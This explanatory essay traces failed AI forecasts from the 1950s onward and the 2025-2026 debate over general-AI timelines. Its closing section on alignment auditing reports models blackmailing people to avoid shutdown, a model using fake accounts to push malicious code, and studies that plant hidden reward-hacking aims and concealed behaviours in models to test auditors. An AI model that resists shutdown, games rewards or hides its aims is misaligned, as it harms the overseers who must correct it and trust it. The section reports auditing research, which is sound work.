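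Minsky probably never made a more extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. It misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as able to explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

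### Obstacles that grew with the problem

The first serious obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that considers every possible sequence of n moves, counting each player's moves separately, must examine about 35ⁿ of them.

| Moves ahead | Sequences | Time at a million sequences a second |
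|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 87 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further in the same time. But on a small puzzle with three choices at each step, the original computer could try every ten-step solution in less than a tenth of a second. Someone who had tested a program only on such puzzles would have seen no sign of this limit.

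Researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion but believed they could solve it. The Dartmouth proposal called trying every possible answer inefficient, and McCarthy wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that people in the field had recognised the problem "from the beginning". Researchers expected to control it with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to ignore. A chess program that could safely discard all but six moves in each position, for example, could look ten moves ahead in about a minute. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

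In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to assess AI, blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. He found that general problem-solving programs always did badly on real problems, and that heuristics worked only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. The best chess programs played about as well as an English county player, and he credited even that to the people whose knowledge the programs used to evaluate positions.

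Lighthill paid special attention to a much-admired program by Terry Winograd of MIT. A user could tell it in English to move coloured blocks around an imaginary table, and ask it what it had done. It could work out what an ambiguous sentence meant because it had a full description of the table. But a large computer could only just run a slow conversation about a few blocks. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from being extended to a much wider range of subjects.

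#### The pen and the box

Machine translation researchers had already found that translation requires general knowledge. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon.

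In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that translation requires knowledge that no dictionary or grammar contains. In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A translator may need this fact or any of countless others like it.

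Possible translations multiply with each ambiguous word, as possible chess games do with each move. If ten words in a sentence each have two possible translations, the sentence has 1,024 versions. The demonstration used 250 selected words, so the programmers could avoid most of these choices.

By 1964 the US government agencies funding machine translation research wanted advice, and a committee called ALPAC examined the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) prints part of a Russian article on space biology as four systems had translated it. One system printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word means both, leaving the reader to choose. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". A third produced "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the author had meant cells of different tissues. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers understood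 29% less than those who read human translations, and took 21% longer. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed human editors to make its output useful, and the edited translations cost more than ordinary human ones.

ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect." It also noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were easier to read than anything the systems of the 1960s had produced from real articles, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging." Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, added that researchers could "come to grips with real problems only above a certain scale" of grammar, dictionary and text. As with fusion machines, the small tests could not reveal the real problems.

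Success on small problems also misled researchers because they assumed that tasks would be as easy or hard for computers as they were for people. Some thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. But a child who has never played chess can recognise a cup, follow a story and pick up a block, and these tasks turned out to be much harder to program than logic. Even impressive successes in logic and games were therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

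### How common was the optimism?

The famous forecasts came from a few people. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications didn't mention how soon general AI might come. He thinks the optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

Some well-informed people were never convinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computers was "almost completely false", and Minsky bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait for it. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth four and the founder of information theory, said at the same discussion that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, whose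 components would work in groups and would not have easily described individual jobs. He warned that such a computer might be very difficult to invent.

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. Many researchers had been disappointed by then, so these answers may differ from what they would have said in 1960.

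Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the field at the time, but probably not if he had spent more than 40. He admits he can't be sure, since he knows how things turned out.

#### Counting the forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date. The dates often differed by 50 years. Forecasts most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, a range that included 34% of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 39% of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, contrary to the common joke that forecasters expect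 AI just in time to save them from dying.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, resulted from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, several people, including I. J. Good, were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again.

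| Who made the forecast | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, which fits the tendency of optimists to join a field and doubters to stay out. The numbers are small, though, and people without a strong opinion about the date rarely publish a forecast. The database also has few early forecasts. Muehlhauser found only five by the earliest AI scientists among the 65 in a cleaned-up version.

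Good's forecasts show how a predicted date can move later. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978, and in 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994. Over those 11 years, his expected wait went from 20 years to 16 and then to 24.

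Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish goals that need only hard work from those that need new ideas. They think people can forecast the first kind fairly well. But they think a forecast of general AI based on steady work is worth little unless the forecaster shows that no new ideas are needed, which the early optimists hadn't done.

### Obstacles that fell

After Simon and Newell published their speech, the same journal printed a letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, with this advice for forecasters: "Never make negative predictions." The advice was a joke at Simon and Newell's expense, but several sceptics did make negative predictions that proved wrong.

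In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the best-known attack on early AI, a RAND report that compared the field to alchemy. Muehlhauser and Armstrong et al. both find much of the report impressive in hindsight. Dreyfus noticed that AI researchers repeatedly had an early success, made grand claims and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He also saw that language depends on context and that people recognise objects without consciously following rules.

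Dreyfus wrongly thought good chess programs were a long way off. Strong players, he argued, notice the promising part of the board without counting through the moves, while a program that counts runs into a combinatorial explosion. In 1967 he lost a game to an MIT program called Mac Hack, though he later insisted that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. He had correctly described how people play, but a computer didn't need to play that way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still counted through moves. It examined about 200 million positions a second, enough to cover every possibility nearly seven moves ahead in three minutes, and methods for skipping irrelevant moves roughly doubled that depth.

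McCarthy, one of the optimists, made the same mistake. In his reply to Lighthill he wrote that master-level chess "will require more than just improving the present methods of searching trees". He thought a program would have to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas. He had also bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978, and lost. Improving tree search turned out to be enough, but it took longer than he had expected.

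Another supposed obstacle came from a theorem that Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969, which showed that simple neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, can't do certain tasks. The easiest example involves one artificial neuron with two inputs, each on or off. The neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total is above a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold will make it fire when exactly one input is on and not otherwise.

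- It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0.
- It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight is greater than t.
- The two weights together are then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are on. It was not supposed to.

A network with another layer of neurons between input and output can do this easily. Researchers knew that, but had no good way to train such a network, and Minsky and Papert suspected that more layers would not help much. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing. In 1986 researchers popularised a training method called backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's errors. Almost all advanced AI is now based on networks with many layers. The theorem was correct, but people had applied it to networks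 it didn't cover, and their belief in the obstacle may have delayed progress.

Lighthill was also wrong about some things. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach" and that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and phones now transcribe speech. His claims that included dates were more accurate. He reported a general view, which proved correct, that nobody would build in the twentieth century a highly general system that could learn and use a large body of knowledge.

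Machine translation shows most clearly how an obstacle can be real without being decisive. Bar-Hillel (1962) was almost certain that the quality of automatic translation, even of scientific papers, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He was right that a translator needs to know about the world, but he thought people would have to supply this knowledge, and that the task was hopeless. His 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising colleagues who trusted statistics too much. Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* describes how the field changed in the 1990s, when large collections of text became available. Programs could then learn from millions of sentences that people had already translated. Today's language models learned from far more text, and have no trouble with Bar-Hillel's example,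 "The box was in the pen", where "pen" means a playpen.

More recent forecasters have also erred in both directions. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Levermore (2023) judged that progress had since been faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and game playing.

### Obstacles to a method and obstacles to a goal

The sceptics were mostly right that a particular method would fail on larger problems, but wrong to conclude that no method would work. Bar-Hillel could not think of any way to give a machine enough knowledge, so he inferred that there wasn't one. Like the optimists, he relied on a failed search that was too narrow, since he had considered only a few of the possible methods. Computer scientists who believed that nobody could speed up 3SUM reasoned in much the same way.

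An objection is much stronger if it applies to every possible method, as conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines. None of the objections described here was that broad. But these are famous mistakes, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the sceptics' less famous objections held up. Shannon's warning held up well. He said that existing computers were the wrong kind for some problems, roughly described a better kind, and in 1963 expected no spectacular results from imitating the brain's neurons for a decade or two.

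The optimists were wrong to say there were no known obstacles, since they could name the combinatorial explosion and the difficulty of writing programs. They thought these obstacles were manageable because their programs had overcome them on small problems. They could have tested this easily by making a problem a little longer or a vocabulary a little larger and measuring how much worse the program did. A translation program that works with 250 words but fails with 500 is unlikely to be ready to translate a scientific journal in a few years, even if nobody can say exactly why it fails.

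## Does a goal with no known obstacle get reached? The dispute over general AI

The early optimists had seen computers play board games and prove simple theorems. Today, people who think general AI is near have seen language models write software and solve famous problems in mathematics, and some of them argue that no obstacles remain.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, criticised this argument in 2023 in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. People often told him that researchers had removed the blockers AI systems once faced on the way to general AI, and that it could now arrive at any time. By general AI he meant something that changes the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. He thought, though not with much confidence, that it needed ideas nobody had yet had. He gave it a 3% to 10% chance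 of arriving within 10 to 15 years, and a 50% chance of arriving by around 2075.

### Why bridges stay up

"Bridges don't hold weight just because there's nothing blocking them from holding weight," Benson-Tilsen wrote. A pile of steel beside a river may be strong enough to make a bridge, but someone still has to work out how to arrange it. Very few arrangements of steel would carry a lorry, just as very few computer programs would keep gaining new abilities without limit.

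If nobody can find a fault in an engineer's complete design for a bridge, that is good evidence that the bridge will stand. Without a design, critics have nothing to find fault with. Benson-Tilsen suspected that most people who saw no obstacles to general AI had no design for it and didn't think they needed one.

Missing knowledge is an obstacle too, but often nobody can name it. In 1800, radio was out of reach because physicists didn't know about electromagnetic waves, but no one at the time could have given that explanation.

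Benson-Tilsen conceded that people can build a system without understanding much about how it performs its task, and that machine-learning researchers do this all the time. But he thought general AI would still take some science and engineering that nobody had done.

### Where things work unless something stops them

Benson-Tilsen accepted that in some settings people can expect success unless they see an obstacle. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, suggested things that grow as an example. A farmer can usually get woollier sheep by breeding from the woolliest ones, without knowing anything about genes. Benson-Tilsen replied that the farmer starts with animals that evolution has already adapted very well. He would expect general AI much sooner if developers were altering and recombining detailed copies of human brains.

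The absence of known obstacles is also evidence when a design is close to ones that already work. An engineer who has built many similar pumps can assume that a new one will work unless she notices something clearly wrong, such as a part that needs an impossibly strong metal. Her experience fills in the details she hasn't yet worked out. Nobody has that kind of experience with general AI, because nobody has built one.

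Benson-Tilsen also accepted that when many capable people in a market are looking for a way to do something, one of them will probably find it if it can be done. Many people are trying to build general AI, so either something very hard stands in their way or someone will succeed.

This is a reasonable forecast that people will make the necessary discoveries. But some people use it to argue that no more discoveries are needed, which Benson-Tilsen calls an accounting mistake. They reason that we already have enough understanding because somebody will supply more if it turns out to be necessary. By the same reasoning, a company could claim it already has the money for a bridge because a bank will lend it more if it runs short. The bank may well do so, but the loan will take time, and the company should not record it as cash.

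To avoid this mistake, a forecaster has to estimate how many discoveries remain and how quickly people will make them, which is much harder than observing that many clever people are working on the problem.

### "We just need X"

People also told Benson-Tilsen that general AI needed only one more thing, such as memory, self-play or the ability to keep learning after training. For example, they said that self-play would soon lead to general AI because models can learn anything with enough data and a model playing against itself can produce unlimited data.

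Benson-Tilsen argues that a paper on an idea such as self-play rarely presents the most powerful version of that idea, so its publication doesn't show that the last obstacle to general AI is gone. A program that plays Go against itself uses self-play. Children playing together do too, in a sense, but their play is much richer and teaches them about far more than one game.

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an example involving memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, provided a kind of memory by summarising long sessions so that the model could keep working after it ran out of room for the full record. But Patel found that the model would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

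### The case for expecting success

Kokotajlo's point about growth may apply to AI better than Benson-Tilsen allowed. A language model's abilities develop during training, often to its developers' surprise. The developers choose the network and the training method, but they don't write the abilities line by line. The network starts from random numbers, so it has no equivalent of a sheep's genes. But it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which might serve the same purpose if it contains enough information about how people think.

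Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued about this in a July 2025 written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen doubted that the writing models learn from contains enough information. Mathematicians publish finished proofs without the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them, so a model trained on their papers gets little information about how they made their discoveries. Demski accepted that a model can't recover everything in a writer's mind from the text, but expected that more of the same training, with gradual improvements, would supply what was missing.

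#### Growing inputs

Nobody knows how much computing power general AI needs. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that developers are more likely to reach the necessary amount in any given year now than before, because they have been increasing their computing power about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history.

Suppose someone thinks general AI needs between one and a trillion times as much computing power as the largest training run so far, and that the requirement is equally likely to fall within any of the 12 factors of ten in that range. Patel put the growth in computing power for the largest runs at just over fourfold a year, which is about a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, in five years. The chance of reaching the requirement in five years is then 3/12, or 25%. If the same thousandfold growth took 20 years, the five-year chance would be only about 6%.

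Benson-Tilsen agrees with this reasoning only if developers are increasing everything that general AI requires. He thinks it also requires deep new ideas about intelligence, and that the supply of those ideas has grown much less. Many of the new researchers work on variations of the same few methods, and when each idea depends on the one before, extra people can't speed up progress much. If there is an even chance that an idea is missing, and a missing idea would not be found in those five years, the 25% falls to 12.5%.

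Growth this fast can't go on for long, because chips, electricity and money will run short. Patel and Demski expected it to slow by about 2030 and the yearly chance of general AI to fall after that. If general AI hasn't been reached by then, that would also be evidence that computing power isn't enough. In the example, the probability that it is enough would fall from 0.5 to 0.43.

#### Changes of method

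Demski began the dialogue by arguing, much as Amodei had, that models had risen from elementary-school level to graduate level in about six years and were unlikely to stop at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that they might well stop there because they learn from what humans write. Demski agreed that this refuted the argument as he had stated it, and offered a better one based on how developers had already got past such limits.

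The first GPT models learned only to continue text, so at best they could do what people had written about in large quantities. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI added training on people's judgements of which answers were better. The model was then limited by what people could recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that had learned to reason by attempting problems with checkable answers and keeping the reasoning that worked. On such problems, a model is limited by what people can test, which may be far beyond what they can do.

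Benson-Tilsen compared this to carriages drawn by one, two, four and then eight horses. Someone extending the trend would have correctly predicted much more powerful vehicles, but no number of horses could pull a skyscraper. He expected AI to keep improving, but through new ideas whose timing nobody could predict.

Demski's record of two changes in under two years is better evidence than a list of removed blockers, because it shows the same companies finding a new method when an old one was reaching its limits. But two changes are few, and neither shows how many more are needed.

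### Whack-a-mole

Before the written dialogue, Demski and Benson-Tilsen had debated in front of an audience. Mateusz, an audience member, compared their exchange to a game of whack-a-mole.

He took the comparison from debates about AI safety. A pessimist names a way AI could go wrong, an optimist suggests a fix, the pessimist names another problem, and so on. Eventually the pessimist says that even if all these fixes work, there will probably be another problem that no one has thought of. The optimist therefore needs a solution that covers every problem, including the ones nobody has named.

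Mateusz used this against Demski's optimism about AI's abilities. Benson-Tilsen would name something that language models did badly, and Demski would suggest how developers might fix it. Mateusz argued that after several rounds, Demski should have expected models to have other shortcomings that nobody had put into words. To be confident that general AI was near, Demski would need to understand intelligence well enough to know that developers could deal with all of them.

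Demski accepted that there might be many more shortcomings, but said developers could deal with each one as it appeared, without a general theory of intelligence, because they could fail and try again. If a training run produces a disappointing model, they have lost money but can start another. He thought safety was different because developers might not get another chance after the first serious failure of a superhuman AI.

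He also said that people needn't deal with all of them, because once models are good enough at AI research, they can take over the work and find the remaining solutions much faster.

The first reply is a good reason to expect general AI eventually, but it doesn't show that it will come soon, because every failed attempt takes time. By Demski's count, companies had made a major change of method about once every two years. At that rate, general AI is about four years away if it needs two more changes, and about ten if it needs five. Demski himself noticed that this pace left time for only one or two more changes by people before his forecast depended on AI doing much of the research. He ended the dialogue giving general AI about a 30% chance of arriving around 2030, down from 50%.

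This delay doesn't apply to his second reply if models can do the research. Benson-Tilsen doubted they could. He said every fix would let models do more tasks without making them more creative, and that general AI needs the kind of ideas most researchers never have. He asked Demski to say either that AI research didn't need such creativity or that models were acquiring it.

Demski thought both were partly true. He considered models slightly creative already, and thought that even a completely uncreative model could help a great deal by finding, combining and testing every published idea about AI. Many good ideas may never have been properly tested, because a professor's design for a thinking machine might take several generations of students 30 years to build.

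### What happened to the obstacles

By late 2026, some of the shortcomings that people had named in 2025 had gone and others had not.

| Shortcoming of language models | Who named it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic errors in proofs of new theorems | Demski, July 2025 | largely overcome |
| No new concepts that mathematicians find interesting | Benson-Tilsen, July 2025 | little sign of change |
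| No insightful science on their own | Benson-Tilsen, July 2025 | disputed |
| Need for far more data than people | Benson-Tilsen, July 2025 | remains |
| No learning on the job | Patel, June 2025 | remains |

#### Proofs

When Demski asked a model to prove a new theorem in 2025, it usually gave a plausible proof with a basic mistake, such as assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer models made the same kind of mistake, but it was harder to spot. He suspected that training had led models to give people what they asked for even when they should have answered "I don't know."

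AI systems overcame this obstacle quickly. Until January 2026, the logician Jeremy Avigad told audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. That November, in a talk called *The Future of Mathematics*, he said that AI had since suddenly become very good at proving theorems. Daniel Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* in September that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier but were now settling major open questions by themselves. One solved a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

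Proof checkers such as Lean also provided a way around the problem Demski described. A checker rejects a proof that assumes its own conclusion, even if the mistake is too well hidden for a person to spot. But Avigad says models have become good at ordinary written proofs too, so checkers can't be the whole explanation.

#### New ideas

In the 2025 dialogue Benson-Tilsen listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

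1. Come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting and useful as the ones human mathematicians invent.
2. Do insightful science on their own.
3. Perform as well as the models of the time after learning from a three-hundredth of the data.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026) supports him on the first. Ord found very little evidence that AI systems could ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics, even though they were beginning to automate proof. VentureBeat also reported in November that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

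The second prediction is harder to judge. Claude's discovery of a faster way to solve 3SUM seems insightful and independent, although the algorithm largely combines known techniques.

Benson-Tilsen had expected some of this. In comments on his 2023 essay, he wrote that AI would do very impressive things on problems it could solve by working through the consequences of existing concepts. He said he would be much more surprised if it reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use. The proofs of 2026 are therefore stronger evidence against people who thought models would never solve important problems than against him. But they also support Demski, who said that combining existing knowledge could take models a very long way.

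The third prediction is about how efficiently models learn. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers had trained models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, and Demski thought larger companies could do much better if they tried. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was far worse than the models of 2025. In November 2026, Patel still said that one of the main differences between people and AI was that people can quickly master an unfamiliar video game.

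#### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that models couldn't improve with practice as a new employee does. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated their work five out of ten. He compared giving a model better instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong.

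Patel saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to language models, but thought there was an even chance that AI would learn any office job as well as a person by 2032. One *AI 2027* author replied that he put even odds on this happening by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. He said models could learn as people do, by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, but were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt.

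The obstacle remained in late November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that models could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. Others think a solution is within reach. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build AI that learns continuously. Networks often lose what they knew when they learn something new, a problem Sutton calls "totally curable" (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

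#### Long tasks and messy ones

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that this length had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be even faster, with models managing eight-hour tasks by then, but there had been no very large jumps.

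Greenblatt's figures describe progress in software engineering, where even a long task may have a clear goal and an answer a computer can check. A model can therefore do well on METR's tasks and still be no use as Patel's video editor.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, thinks the gap between such clean tasks and messy ones is among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. He describes attempts to measure it, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

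### Whether the remaining obstacles matter

Patel has greatly shortened his own timeline, although the obstacle he named remains. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

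Patel now thinks AI itself will solve the problem of learning on the job, much as Demski suggested that models could take over solving such problems. In mathematics the most valuable work is often a new concept, such as a group, and models have shown little ability to produce these. Patel argues that AI companies, by contrast, mostly need changes of any kind that make training cheaper or models better, and they can test each change by measuring the result. A model that is very persistent and good at connecting known ideas could therefore make rapid progress.

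Cindy Wu, who replied to Patel online, objected that someone has to define what to measure. In her view, turning a vague goal such as intelligence into a score that a model can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it learns a new game. He also noted that some methods had proved useful far beyond the task they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate text, and it later worked well for generating images.

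There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that most of the increase was probably due to the company's use of AI. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen thought AI was unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that leads to general AI. But he didn't count companies' ordinary work as such research, so he could accept METR's figure and still disagree with Patel.

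Patel says that more discoveries are needed and gives reasons to think AI will make them quickly, so he isn't making the accounting mistake. His forecast depends on whether the missing discoveries are the kind models are good at making, and the 2026 results don't settle that.

#### Why the same proof persuades some people and not others

Benson-Tilsen says that when a model does something people thought required general intelligence, they should become more confident both that the model is more intelligent than they had thought and that the task requires less intelligence. He thinks people tend to forget the second possibility.

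Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is creative and, independently, a 20% chance that it could prove a certain conjecture without being creative. If a creative model would certainly find a proof, the chance of a proof is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. When the model succeeds, Anna should raise her probability that it is creative to 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36, and her probability that the conjecture didn't need creativity to about 0.71. Ben also starts at 10% for creativity but thinks there is a 60% chance that the conjecture doesn't need it. The same proof should raise his probability that the model is creative to only about 0.16.

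Ben's position is reasonable if he said beforehand that the conjecture might not need creativity, but much less so if he decides this only after seeing the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who promise to change their minds when AI does some dramatic thing, then name a different thing once it has. Demski similarly complained in the dialogue that people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do.

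Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to name tests, partly because a model might pass one without showing what the test was meant to show. For example, someone could pass his test about data by training a small model on the inner workings of a large one that had learned from the usual huge amount of data. He still named three tests in advance, so the results can count against his view.

#### What remains in dispute

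Benson-Tilsen's general point is that the lack of a named obstacle is weak evidence that a goal is near, unless someone has a design, a close precedent or a good reason to think that others will soon supply what is missing. The events of 2026 haven't refuted this. They haven't refuted Demski's point either, since within about a year researchers overcame one of the shortcomings that he and Benson-Tilsen had discussed.

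Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast looks harder to defend than his argument. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November 2026 discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. Asked how likely it was that an explosion in AI's abilities would make it more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said around 20%, although his median date for the automation of all work was 2040. Kokotajlo said above 50%. Even Erdil therefore gave a higher probability for a little over two years than Benson-Tilsen had given for 10 or 15 years, though their definitions differ.

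Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they influence one another and respond to the same reports. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collected forecasts from several people who reconsidered their dates after a single METR report. Demski said in 2025 that his estimate depended on whom he had been talking to. After talking with Benson-Tilsen he expected superintelligence to be decades away, but after talking with Kokotajlo he expected it in less than ten years.

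Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that the same year will bring robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store.

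## What a clean alignment test rules out

People also apply the no-obstacles argument to alignment. Developers test a new model for signs that it would deceive or harm people, find few or none, and conclude that the model is safe. The obstacle here is a serious hidden flaw, such as a goal that the model conceals from its developers. A clean result is more reassuring when the test has a higher probability, d, of detecting such a flaw if it exists.

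### How automated auditing works

AI companies now use models to do much of this testing. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, explains the method in *Alignment is not solved*. An auditing model receives a scenario and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A third model, the judge, then scores what happened. In one scenario the tested model is a shopping assistant on the dark web, and in another it faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people. Leike calls the method very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment so far.

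An audit can miss a flaw at any of three steps. Suppose the auditing model has a 0.8 chance of setting up a situation that could bring out the flaw, the tested model has a 0.7 chance of showing it there, and the judge has a 0.9 chance of recognising it. Then d, the chance that the audit catches the flaw, is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. Even a perfect judge would raise it only to 0.56.

Leike reports rapid progress on this measure during 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it. Some earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained its models against this kind of behaviour, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate in its tests was essentially zero.

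The record for 2026 is more mixed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

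### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

If audits turn up less misbehaviour than they used to, models may have fewer flaws or auditors may be missing more of them. To find out which, researchers need to know how often auditors find a flaw that is present. They can measure this by training models to have particular flaws and checking how often auditors find them without being told what they are.

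Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks did this in a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks's team taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these errors. It then began to exploit others it had only read about. The team also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

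Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of them found the hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

Three successes out of four suggest a d of 0.75, but the estimate is very rough. Auditors with a d of only 0.4 would do at least as well 18% of the time. The four teams were also looking for the same flaw in the same model, and they had different access to it. Outside testers who can only send messages have access similar to that of the team that failed.

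#### Fifty-six flawed models

Human auditors can't repeat a test like this once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

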